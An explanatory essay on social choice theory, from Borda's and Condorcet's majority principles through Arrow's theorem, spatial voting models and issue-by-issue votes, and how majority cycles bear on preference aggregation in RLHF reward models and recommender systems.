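# Social choice with several dimensions: extending Condorcet's majority principle in recommender systems and foundation models

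## What do classical voting rules do, and why do they return one ranking?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group, such as an electorate, jury or committee, can turn its members' differing preferences into a common decision. Majority voting between pairs of candidates goes back at least to the medieval writer Ramon Llull, but the theory itself dates from the 1780s, when two French scholars, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, compared ways of counting ballots. The economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. In the 2020s, artificial intelligence researchers became interested in it because a chatbot or a music service also has to serve people who disagree.

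A classical voting rule takes everybody's ranking of a few options and returns a single ranking, or a single winner, for the whole group. A music service, by contrast, has a vast catalogue, a listener may care about several qualities of a song at once, and the service can play different songs to different people. Whether Condorcet's idea of majority choice still makes sense there depends partly on what the idea was for, and on which features of the classical rules came from the particular problems their inventors were trying to solve.

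### Rankings, majorities and points

A voting rule takes a *preference profile* as input, which is the list of everyone's rankings of the options. An option is anything a group could choose or rank, such as a candidate, a policy or a film. Each person's ranking covers every option, may contain ties, and is transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It doesn't record how strongly the person feels. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014), so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.

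The commonest voting rule uses very little of this. Each elector names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, a memoir whose ideas he had first presented to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, showed how badly that can go with 21 electors and three candidates:

| Electors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
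| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C, but 13 of the 21 electors put A last. In head-to-head votes, C beats both A and B by 13 to 8. C is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. (Some authors also include an option that only ties.) Condorcet made the same complaint in his *Essai* of 1785, using an example with 60 voters that Barnett translates in *The French Connection*. A has the most first places, with 23, and C has the fewest, with 18, but C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19.

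Borda's remedy was to award points by position. With three candidates, a last place earns one point, a second place two and a first place three. In his example with 21 electors, A gets 37 points, B gets 42 and C gets 47. He justified the equal steps by arguing that if we know only that an elector placed B between A and C, we have no reason to put B closer to one than to the other. He then proved that the points carry the same information as each candidate's total votes in pairwise contests. Those totals are 16 for A, 21 for B and 26 for C, which is each candidate's points minus the number of electors. Dividing each total by the 42 comparisons the candidate takes part in gives the *Borda score*, which is how often voters prefer the option to another option drawn at random. Here the scores are about 0.38 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.62 for C.

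Borda and Condorcet agree on C, but their principles can select different winners. In an example from Condorcet with 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, while B beats C by 69 to 12. A is the Condorcet winner. B wins on Borda's count because its large victory over C gives it more votes across all the pairwise contests, 109 against A's 101. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, which Borda's rule does not always do.

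The words "whenever one exists" matter. Take three voters with these rankings:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *majority cycle*, and it arises even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. There is no Condorcet winner, so Condorcet-consistency does not constrain the rule here. Borda scores do not separate the options either, since all three score one half. If every profile is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and options grow, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

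### Arrow's theorem

Cycles might be a defect of majority voting alone, in which case another rule could avoid them. Earlier writers had studied the properties of individual rules. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) and a 1951 book, Arrow instead listed conditions that any decent rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. The modern version has five conditions.

| Condition | What a rule must do | A rule that gives up only this condition |
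|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Work for every possible preference profile | Pairwise majority voting, confined to profiles where it yields a proper ranking |
| Social ordering | Return a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Pairwise majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | Rank A above B if everyone strictly prefers A to B | A fixed ranking that ignores the voters |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Use no preferences except those between A and B when ordering A and B | Borda's points |
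| Non-dictatorship | Give no one person the power to settle every comparison on which that person has a strict preference | Copying one person's ranking |

Arrow proved that with three or more options and two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions. Instead of weak Pareto, his original list required that an option not rank lower because people come to like it better, and that no comparison be fixed in advance regardless of what people want. Together with independence, these two requirements imply weak Pareto.

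As the right-hand column shows, any four of the conditions are easy to satisfy. Most of the argument since has concerned independence, which is also the hardest condition to picture. If one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, and a first place earns four points, a second three, and so on, then B has 11 points and A has 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 and A leads with 10, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Without independence, then, the first voter, who prefers A, had a reason to rank B last dishonestly. Borda, who proposed this scoring scheme, is said to have answered that it was for honest people.

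Arrow's argument for independence was weaker. He argued that if a candidate dies after the ballot, the result among the survivors should not depend on where voters had ranked the dead candidate. But nobody's preferences change in this example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem observes, whereas independence concerns what happens when preferences do change. Independence also rules out using voters' opinions of a third candidate who is still alive, and those opinions seem relevant. So it is not obviously unreasonable for a designer to give up independence, though doing so exposes the voting rule to tactical voting and means the result can shift with preferences about other options.

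Another way to avoid the impossibility is to ask voters for more than a ranking. If people grade options on a scale whose words mean the same to everyone, a group can rank options by their median grade and satisfy versions of all five conditions. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if we can measure how strongly each person holds their preferences, unless we can also compare those strengths between people. Arrow thought such comparisons meaningless, which is why his rule takes only rankings as input.

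### Why the result was one ranking

Borda's insistence on a single ranking has a different origin. He wrote about filling a post, which only one person can hold. In a closing paragraph, he added that his results also apply to the deliberations of societies and companies, since these are elections among opinions. There too, the body must adopt one opinion for all its members.

Condorcet's reasons were more philosophical. Most of his book is about when groups such as juries and assemblies decide correctly, and only a small part is about elections. He treated a vote as a judgement that could be true or false. If three jurors each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and this figure approaches 100 per cent as jurors are added. Barnett explains that Condorcet extended this view to candidates by breaking a ballot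 into propositions such as "C is better than A" and looking for the consistent set of propositions most likely to be true, which forms a ranking. On this view, there is one right ranking for everybody, and voters can be wrong about it. The argument works well for verdicts but much less well for songs, because two listeners can disagree about a song without either being mistaken.

In the 1940s Black, who had independently rediscovered majority cycles, looked for conditions that rule them out. Vlek, in *Duncan Black*, summarises his setting as a committee whose members vote on a given set of motions or candidates, each member having a definite ranking. Black's best-known result also assumes that these rankings are *single-peaked*, which means that the options lie along a line, like tax rates or temperatures, and each member has a favourite point and likes options less and less as they move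 away from it in either direction.

For example, five committee members are setting a budget, and their favourite figures are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 million. The median is 40. Against any higher figure, such as 55, 40 wins at least three votes, because the members at 10, 20 and 40 all have their peaks at or below 40 and the higher figure is further from those peaks. Against any lower figure, the members at 40, 70 and 90 form the majority for the same reason. The median member's favourite therefore beats every other figure and is the Condorcet winner. This result is the *median voter theorem*. The average of the five favourites, 46 million, loses to 40. If the highest favourite were 900 million instead of 90, the average would rise to 208, but the winner would still be 40.

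Black also showed that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, pairwise majorities produce a full ranking with no cycles. Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's other conditions. The three-voter cycle cannot occur on a line. Of any three options on a line, one lies in the middle, and a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks it last. In the cycle, each option is some voter's last choice, so none of them can be the middle one. With an even number of voters, ties can spoil the ranking. Theorists fix this by adding a fictitious voter.

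Single-peakedness requires people to agree on how the options are arranged along a line, though they may disagree about which option is best. Such agreement is plausible for a budget but much less so for options with several features that matter, and a second feature can be enough to break the guarantee.

Arrow's theory ranks options with many features as wholes. The options are "social states", each a complete description of a society: how much of each commodity every person has, how much labour each person supplies, what goes into each kind of production, and how much the community spends on collective activities. Arrow noted that a social state can be treated as a vector with one entry per component. But each person orders the complete states from best to worst by whatever standards that person thinks relevant, including equality and self-interest. The voting rule uses only these orderings,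 not the components of the states.

Arrow's proof uses an example in which two people share ten units of each of two goods. In the three possible divisions, the first person gets 5 and 1, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the second person gets the rest. If there were only one good and both people were selfish, their rankings would be known in advance, because each would prefer more. But in these divisions, getting more of one good always means getting less of the other, so Arrow had no grounds for excluding any ranking by either person. The second good therefore allows the full variety of preferences on which the impossibility depends.

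Arrow argued by analogy with a rational consumer that society should have a full ranking and not merely a choice. A community will face the same kind of choice repeatedly, sometimes with one of the options missing. If it has ranked all the options once, it can always take the highest one still available. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this treats a group as if it were a person. In the book's second edition, Arrow gave another reason, that a ranking makes the result independent of the route by which a group reaches it. In the three-voter cycle, by contrast, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. If the group first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C and then puts the winner against A, A wins.

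### Language models and recommender systems

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its output. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) describes the usual steps. Developers first train a model on examples. They then ask human evaluators to rate or rank its responses for qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and use these judgements to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every response one number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher numbers. In voting terms, the evaluators are the voters, the responses are the options, and the reward gives the collective ranking, which is closely related to Borda's. The developers may not have chosen a voting rule deliberately.

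A *recommender system* selects items such as songs, films or products for each of many users. It usually represents a user by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that may summarise past behaviour, demographic data or stated tastes. In one popular technique, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, developers assume that a user prefers an item they clicked to one they passed over. They fit a score for each pair of embedding and item, and the difference between two items' scores determines the probability that the user prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a large difference means the user almost certainly prefers the higher-scoring item. The output is again a ranking by score, but each embedding can have its own ranking.

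Recommender systems and foundation models break assumptions that Borda, Condorcet, Black and Arrow could make, including that the list of options is short and settled. Arrow's problem starts only after the options and the people are fixed. Borda already found separate pairwise votes awkward with many candidates, and a catalogue of 10,000 songs has 49,995,000 pairs. Nobody could list all the possible responses of a language model, and most of them do not exist until the model produces them. This does not weaken Arrow's theorem, since if no satisfactory rule exists for one fixed set of options, presumably none exists for a changing set either.

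Developers also lack complete rankings. An evaluator compares a few responses and a listener reacts to a few songs, so developers never observe a preference profile, only scattered comparisons from different people. When those comparisons conflict, statisticians usually treat the conflict as noise in each person's choices. Heymann instead proposes that every user has definite preferences, which look random because the system cannot tell users apart. Suppose two thirds of the users with a given embedding prefer A to B. Under the noise interpretation, each of them leans towards A, whereas under Heymann's, a third of them want B. Heymann's interpretation also explains how pooled comparisons can form a cycle when no individual's do, as in the three-voter example. Giving each item a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle.

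The most important assumption in classical voting rules is that everyone gets the same result. A music service, by contrast, can play jazz to one listener and metal to another. If it had every listener's full ranking, it could give each one their favourite without a vote. But it has only an embedding for each listener, and listeners with the same embedding may still disagree, so it has to aggregate their preferences. Heymann offers an algorithm for finding what the majority wants within each group that shares an embedding.

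### What the classical theory left out

Heymann claims more broadly that social choice theorists built a framework for combining preferences but did not develop it for the multidimensional applications typical of AI. This is a fair description of the field's founding problems. Filling a post, reaching a verdict and choosing a point on a line leave little room for several dimensions. Arrow's social states can have any number of dimensions, but the rule uses only their positions in each person's ranking.

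Arrow's framework allows personalized results in principle, because a social state already specifies what each person gets. For a recommender system, each option would be a complete assignment of items to users. But there are 3,486,784,401 ways to assign one of three songs to each of twenty listeners, and each listener would have to rank them all, so the framework gives no practical help with personalization.

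The claim is too strong as a description of the whole field, though. Political scientists have studied voters and candidates positioned in a space of several attributes since at least the 1960s. Economists have applied Arrow's conditions to bundles of many goods. Research on judgement aggregation, which grew out of a 1986 study of courts by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, deals with groups that must settle several connected questions. Also in 1986, Arrow and Hervé Raynaud published a book on industrial decisions with many criteria. Heymann's own experiments use the standard set-up from political science, in which users and options are points on a plane and each user prefers the nearest option. Heymann's problem is new in combining many attributes, partial information about each user, and permission to give different users different results.

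"Dimension" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a theorem about one may not hold for another.

A dimension is often an attribute, a measurable feature on which options differ, such as the length of a film or the price of a policy. Black's line represents a single attribute, which raises the question of what happens to his median voter when there are two.

A dimension can also mean an issue, one of several questions that people could decide separately and whose answers together make up an outcome. A town that votes on a swimming pool and on a tax rise has two issues and four possible outcomes. With ten yes-or-no issues, it has 1,024. Separate votes may produce a combination that nobody wants, since a resident may want the pool only if the tax pays for it.

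Within one person, a dimension may be a criterion for judging options. Someone comparing three chatbot answers on accuracy, kindness and brevity may find that the three resulting rankings follow the same pattern as those in the three-voter cycle. If the person prefers whichever answer does better on most criteria, their own preferences form a cycle. Kenneth May used this analogy between criteria and voters in 1954 to explain why experimenters had found cycles in people's pairwise choices.

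Finally, users differ from one another, and a recommender system records these differences as the coordinates of an embedding. Describing users in more detail has nearly the opposite effect to describing options by more attributes. It divides users into smaller groups with less disagreement inside each, and in the limit every group contains one person and there is no voting problem. Adding attributes gives people more to disagree about and removes the single line on which Black's result depends. On Heymann's plane, the same two coordinates locate both users and options, so the number of coordinates alone is not enough to determine whether a majority winner has become easier or harder to find.

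## Does a majority winner survive when options differ in two or more attributes?

Black's median voter wins because all the options lie along one line. To study options with more attributes, political scientists use the *spatial model*, in which every option is a point in a space with one coordinate for each attribute. Each voter has an *ideal point*, the combination of attributes they like best, and prefers the nearer of any two options to that point. With two attributes the space is a plane, and if voters can propose any point on it, there is almost never a majority winner. Even so, committees tend to reach moderate decisions, and majority cycles are less common in people's judgements of AI output than they would be if people ranked at random.

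### Three voters on a plane

Suppose a committee of three is deciding how much to change spending on parks and on roads, in millions. Each point gives the change for parks first and the change for roads second. Voter 1's ideal point is (0, 0), or no change, voter 2's is (6, 0), and voter 3's is (3, 6). The three proposals are x, y and z. Voter 1's distance from y, for example, is √(5² + 2²), or about 5.39.

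| Voter | Distance to x = (2, 0) | Distance to y = (5, 2) | Distance to z = (2, 4) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at (0, 0) | 2.00 | 5.39 | 4.47 | x, z, y |
| 2, at (6, 0) | 4.00 | 2.24 | 5.66 | y, x, z |
| 3, at (3, 6) | 6.08 | 4.47 | 2.24 | z, y, x |

Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to x, so y beats x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer z to y, so z beats y. But voters 1 and 2 prefer x to z, so x beats z, and the three proposals form a majority cycle.

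A fourth proposal cannot solve the problem, because every point on the plane loses to some other point. If a proposal lies off the straight line through two voters' ideal points, the nearest point on that line is closer to both of them, and together they outvote the third voter. To avoid losing this way, a proposal would have to lie on all three such lines, but the lines form a triangle and have no point in common.

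### Plott's symmetry condition

The argument fails if the three ideal points lie on one straight line. If voter 3 moves to (3, 0), between the other two, that point becomes the majority winner, as on Black's line. But a small move off the line leaves no majority winner. If voter 3 moves to (3, 0.1), voters 1 and 2 prefer (3, 0) to voter 3's ideal point because it is slightly nearer to both of them. But (3, 0) now loses to (2.99, 0.05), which voters 1 and 3 prefer.

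The economist Charles Plott worked out the general condition for a majority winner in 1967. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, gives a version for an odd number of voters who prefer options nearer their ideal points. A point is the majority winner if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it, though not necessarily at equal distances. If no two voters share an ideal point, the condition is also necessary.

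If five voters at (0, 0), (4, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −1) each prefer the nearer of two options, (0, 0) is the majority winner. The second and third voters lie on opposite sides of the centre, and so do the fourth and fifth. Any other point is farther from the central voter and nearer to at most one member of each pair, so it gets at most two of the five votes. But if the voter at (0, 3) moves to (0.5, 3), then (0, 0) loses to (0.1, −0.01) by three votes to two, because the new point is nearer to the voters at (4, 0), (0.5, 3) and (0, −1).

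As Slutsky (1979) explains in *Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting*, Plott's own version concerns the gradients of people's preferences at a point, meaning the direction in which each person would most like to move from there. It does not depend on straight-line distance. The balance it requires is just as delicate, because an exact balance has probability zero if people's ideal points vary independently and continuously.

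### How far a majority can wander

Without a majority winner, the cycles extend far beyond x, y and z. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if voters prefer options nearer to their ideal and every option loses to some other, a chain of majority votes leads from any option in the space to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved nearly the same result under much weaker assumptions. It requires only that voters' preferences are continuous, so that a tiny change in an option never causes a jump in how much a voter likes it, and that no two voters have identical preferences even within a small region.

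Suppose the committee of three starts at x and votes on three more proposals in turn, each against the previous winner.

| Proposal | Who votes for it | Voter 1's distance | Voter 2's distance | Voter 3's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the starting point | | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| (8, 3) | 2 and 3 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| (−2, 8) | 1 and 3 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| (−2, −7) | 1 and 2 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 13.9 |

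Each proposal wins by two votes to one, yet all three voters would rather be back at x. In every round, two voters gain a little and the third loses a lot. The loser then joins one of the winners to overturn the result at the other winner's expense.

According to Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, McKelvey's theorem implies that someone who alone controls the agenda can almost always obtain whatever outcome they want. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, took up the worry that if "anything can happen" under majority rule, it is unclear what political scientists can hope to explain. But the agenda setter must know everyone's preferences, voters must choose the nearer option each time without looking ahead, and nobody else may make a proposal. In the example, if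 any other member could propose x again at the end, x would win unanimously.

A theorem that Norman Schofield published in 1978 is often confused with McKelvey's. Schofield assumed that preferences are smooth (differentiable) and asked where majorities can move a policy continuously. McKelvey's chains need jumps, such as the second vote above, which moves the policy from (8, 3) to (−2, 8), across the triangle of ideal points. Miller explains that on a plane, continuous movement essentially keeps the policy inside the Pareto set, the region where no change would help one voter without hurting another. For the committee of three, this set is the triangle itself. With an odd number of voters and three or more dimensions, however, continuous paths can generally lead almost anywhere.

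Even where jumps are possible, one vote can move the outcome only a limited distance. A median line is a straight line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and the *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If Plott's condition holds, all the median lines meet at the winning point and the yolk has radius zero. For the committee of three, the yolk is the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides, with centre at about (3, 1.85) and radius 1.85. Miller shows that an option beats any option that is more than twice the radius further from the yolk's centre. One vote can therefore move the outcome outwards by at most 3.7 here, and the three votes in the table move it by 3.0, 2.8 and 2.2.

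In a large electorate the yolk is usually small. In simulations with several hundred randomly placed voters, its radius was only about a quarter of its size in small groups, so reaching an extreme policy would take a long series of majority votes. But the yolk can be large when the electorate is polarised. In one of Miller's examples, 218 voters cluster on the left and 217 on the right, and the large yolk lies against the inner edge of the left cluster. If a single voter changes sides, the yolk moves to the other cluster.

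### Restoring stability

One remedy is to require more than a simple majority to change the current policy. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that with m attributes, some option is always safe from defeat if a change needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. With two attributes, this means more than two thirds. Exactly two thirds is not enough, because two members of the committee of three can always agree on a change. With ten attributes the threshold rises to 91 per cent, and with a hundred it passes 99 per cent, which in practice gives nearly everyone a veto.

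*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that, under certain conditions, a 64 per cent majority rule produces no cycles, however many attributes the options have. The result requires a degree of social consensus, in the form of restrictions on each person's preferences and on how preferences vary across the population. In the simplest case, voters prefer nearer options and the density of their ideal points is concave, which means roughly that voters thin out steadily from a single peak and do not form separate clusters. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) relaxed these conditions and showed that no option can beat the average voter's favourite under a 64 per cent rule.

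The figure of 64 per cent comes from geometry. Suppose voters are evenly spread over a triangle and the current policy is at its centre of gravity. A rival wins the votes of everyone on its side of the line halfway between the two policies. The centre of gravity lies on the other side, and such a line can cut off at most five ninths of the triangle (56 per cent). This maximum rises with more dimensions but never exceeds 1 − 1/e, about 63.2 per cent. The 64 per cent result depends on having enough voters in the middle, because if they all sit at the three corners instead, two thirds of them can agree on a change.

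These thresholds are guarantees for the worst case, and a lower one often works. In Miller's examples with 435 voters, some option is safe when a change needs 230 votes, or 53 per cent, even with the polarised electorate. But a higher threshold protects the existing policy rather than finding a better one, and when many policies are safe, the result depends on which of them the group started with.

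Another approach keeps simple majority voting but rules out options that are hard to defend. One option *covers* another if it beats the other and also beats everything that the other beats. In the agenda above, x covers (−2, −7) because x is closer to every voter. The *uncovered set*, which Miller proposed in 1980, contains the options that no other option covers. In the spatial model, it lies inside the Pareto set and within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. In Miller's computer searches, its edge was usually about 2 to 2.5 radii from the centre. An option in this set can defeat any other in at most two votes. Several theories of how people compete for votes, form coalitions or vote strategically predict outcomes inside the uncovered set, so there is some reason to expect moderate results even without a majority winner. But the uncovered set does not always narrow the choice. If x,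 y and z are the only proposals, none covers another, so all three remain.

Laboratory committees also tend to choose options near the centre. In experiments published in 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott asked five-member committees to pick a point on a plane by majority vote. They assigned each member preferences and paid members more the better the result suited those preferences. The committees chose points close to the majority winner when there was one, and their choices still clustered when there was none. Miller adds that other experimental results fall in the uncovered set. Any member could make a proposal in Fiorina and Plott's experiments, so those experiments do not show what happens when one person controls the agenda.

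### Cycles in AI preference data

A developer who tests each new version of a chatbot against the current one and keeps the version most testers prefer is also holding a series of majority votes. If testers' preferences contain cycles, a long run of successful tests may not end with a better chatbot. We can't infer how likely this is from McKelvey's theorem, because it assumes that every point in the space is available. A finite set of responses can contain a majority winner even if the full space has none.

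Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses to a prompt grows. They assumed that three or more *labellers* (the people who compare responses) each independently draw a complete ranking of all n responses. In the first version of the theorem, every ranking is equally likely, and the chance of at least one majority cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding cycles therefore falls exponentially with n.

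The second version uses the *Luce model*, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeller ranks the responses by repeatedly picking one from those that remain, with probability proportional to its weight. The same kind of bound holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, though the constants depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

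Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If there are three labellers and all rankings are equally likely, any given group of three responses has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 43 per cent. With 300 responses, it is above 99 per cent.

In this theorem, the number of responses grows, not the number of labellers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) mistakenly describes it as a result about a growing pool of labellers. If the number of responses is fixed and their weights differ, adding labellers has the opposite effect. Cycles disappear because the majority in each pair increasingly favours the response with the higher weight.

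A cycle among three poor responses may not matter if a fourth response beats them all. But Liu and colleagues also proved that the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of responses, n, grows. It falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three labellers and approaching 1/n with many. The chance tends to zero even if one response has a much larger weight than the rest, because with bounded weights every new response still has a real chance of beating it.

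Both results depend heavily on how labellers draw their rankings. If labellers cared only about length and had single-peaked preferences, an odd number of them would produce no cycles, however many responses they ranked. Some responses are also so bad that practically nobody would choose them over a good one, and bounded weights do not allow for this. The theorems show what happens when labellers disagree at random and all the responses are serious competitors.

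With only three responses, cycles are uncommon even without shared tastes. A population can be divided in any proportions among the six strict rankings of three responses. If all such divisions are equally likely, the chance of a cycle in a very large population is 1/16, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012). Liu and colleagues found a similar figure, about 6 per cent, by simulation.

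Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured how often cycles occur in real preferences in *TASTE*. They had ten professional designers, in two groups of five, rank graphic designs from four image generators on nine criteria, with 80 prompts per criterion. For comparison, they repeatedly sampled four options and five people from existing data on films, sushi and AI-generated images. The table gives the share of four-option sets that contained a majority cycle.

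| Rankings by five people | Sets of four options with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| AI-generated images from four leading generators | 6.0% |
| AI-generated graphic designs, by criterion | 6.2% to 15.0% |

Every rate is below the random one, although the difference is not statistically clear for five of the nine design criteria. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ordering, with individual differences, rather than belonging to factions with conflicting tastes. The cycle rates alone are not enough to support this conclusion. If three of the five designers agreed on one ranking and the other two held the reverse, the majority would follow the three and there would be no cycle.

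These rates are compatible with Liu and colleagues' main conclusion. If 6 per cent of sets of four images contain a cycle, then at least 1.5 per cent of groups of three form one. A collection of 300 comparable images can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and if cycles occurred independently across these groups, the chance of at least one would be about 78 per cent. So a large collection of responses probably contains a cycle even when people agree far more than chance would predict.

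The evidence is more encouraging on the separate question of whether there is a majority winner at the top. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86 per cent of the elections have a Condorcet winner, although in some of the datasets few do. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) describes a Finnish experiment in which 38 of 41 topics had a winning proposal. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, GPT-4 beats every other model in the selection that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines. However, these cases involve a limited number of candidates, proposals or models, whereas a language model can produce a practically endless supply of responses.

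*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses Chatbot Arena in more detail, using 15,001 votes between 32 models. It measures how much of the variation in the models' head-to-head results is cyclic, meaning that it can't be reproduced by giving each model a single score. The share was 4.2 per cent, against an average of 2.5 per cent from sampling noise alone, and noise would produce a share this high less than 1 per cent of the time. The cyclic part is therefore probably real, but it is small. Using the best single score for each model loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison, out of the maximum of one bit that a vote can carry. The votes also pool different people and kinds of question, which can create cycles by itself.

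Cycles are much easier to find when the voters are performance measures instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) has three measures at a time, which can include speed and answer length, vote on which of two language models is better at a subject. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. This figure is not directly comparable with the rates for designs or films, because a subject counted if any combination of models and measures produced a cycle.

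The number of attributes a system can distinguish also affects how many cycles appear in its data. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that form a cycle, each winning one comparison by two thirds to one third. If a reward model's embedding records only one feature, and the first and third responses share that feature, the model has to give them the same score, so it cannot represent the preference between them and the cycle does not appear. A second feature lets the model distinguish all three responses, but then no set of scores fits all three comparisons. They tested this on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added dimensions to the embedding, the error from merging different responses fell and the error from conflicting preferences rose. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

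## Can people vote on each issue separately?

Majority cycles arise when people compare whole packages of attributes. Towns and legislatures often avoid such comparisons by voting on one question at a time, which also saves a lot of work. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008) point out in *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains* that voters would not want to spend hours ranking all 1,024 outcomes of ten yes-or-no issues, but anyone can answer ten questions. Voters could avoid ranking every outcome by naming only their favourite, but 100 voters might then name 100 different outcomes. They could also choose from a shortlist, but whoever draws it up would have a lot of power over the result.

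### Separable preferences

A person's preferences are *separable* if their preferred answer on each issue doesn't depend on what the group decides about the other issues. In an example from Chevaleyre and colleagues, five residents are deciding whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court.

| Residents | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pool only | Court only | Neither | Both |
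| 2 | Court only | Pool only | Neither | Both |
| 1 | Both | Pool only | Court only | Neither |

Only the fifth resident has separable preferences. The other four want a pool if there is no court, and a court if there is no pool, so their answer to "Do you want a pool?" depends on whether the court is built. Experiments suggest that most people in this position answer as if the other issues will be decided the way they want. In that case the pool and the court each win by 3 to 2, and the town builds both, which is the worst outcome for four of the five residents. Lang and Xia (2016), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, give an example with three issues in which separate votes produce the outcome that every voter ranks last.

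Separability is a strong assumption. With two yes-or-no issues, 8 of the 24 possible rankings of the outcomes are separable. With three issues, 384 of 40,320 are, or less than 1 per cent. Real preferences aren't random, but budgets alone often make a person's answer on one issue depend on the answer to another.

If everyone's preferences are separable, voters can answer each question honestly without regretting it later, and separate majority votes select the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. But the result can still be worse for everybody than some other outcome. Lang and Xia describe three voters with these preferences:

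| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Most important issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 1 |

The majority answers are yes, yes and no. Each voter wins on two issues but loses on the one they care about most. Since each would give up the other two issues to win that one, all three prefer the opposite answers of no, no and yes. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Lewis Kornhauser proved that with three or more issues, any method of settling each one separately can produce a result that everyone likes less than another possible result, unless it lets one person decide everything.

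### Winning each issue and losing overall

This cannot happen if voters care equally about every issue and simply prefer outcomes that match more of their answers. Separate votes can still give surprising results, though. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, describe 13 voters and three yes-or-no questions:

| Ballot | YYY | YYN | YNY | NYY | YNN | NYN | NNY | NNN |
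|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In this example of the *multiple-election paradox*, "No" wins each question by 7 to 6, so the result is NNN, the only combination nobody voted for.

Something similar happened in California in 1990, when voters faced 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found that nobody had voted for the combination that won there. This is not surprising, since there were 268 million possible combinations. A clearer example is the vote on three related proposals to borrow money for the environment. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen. By comparison, 26 per cent had voted yes to all three and 25 per cent had voted no to all three.

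A combination that nobody chose may still be a good compromise. Brams and colleagues proved that the issue-by-issue winner always agrees with the largest total number of voters' answers. In the 13-voter example, nine people agree with NNN on two of the three questions. If voters prefer outcomes that match more of their answers, NNN is also the Condorcet winner. It beats YYY by 9 to 4, each combination with one Y by 7 to 6, and each combination with two Ys by 3 to 2 (the other eight voters are indifferent).

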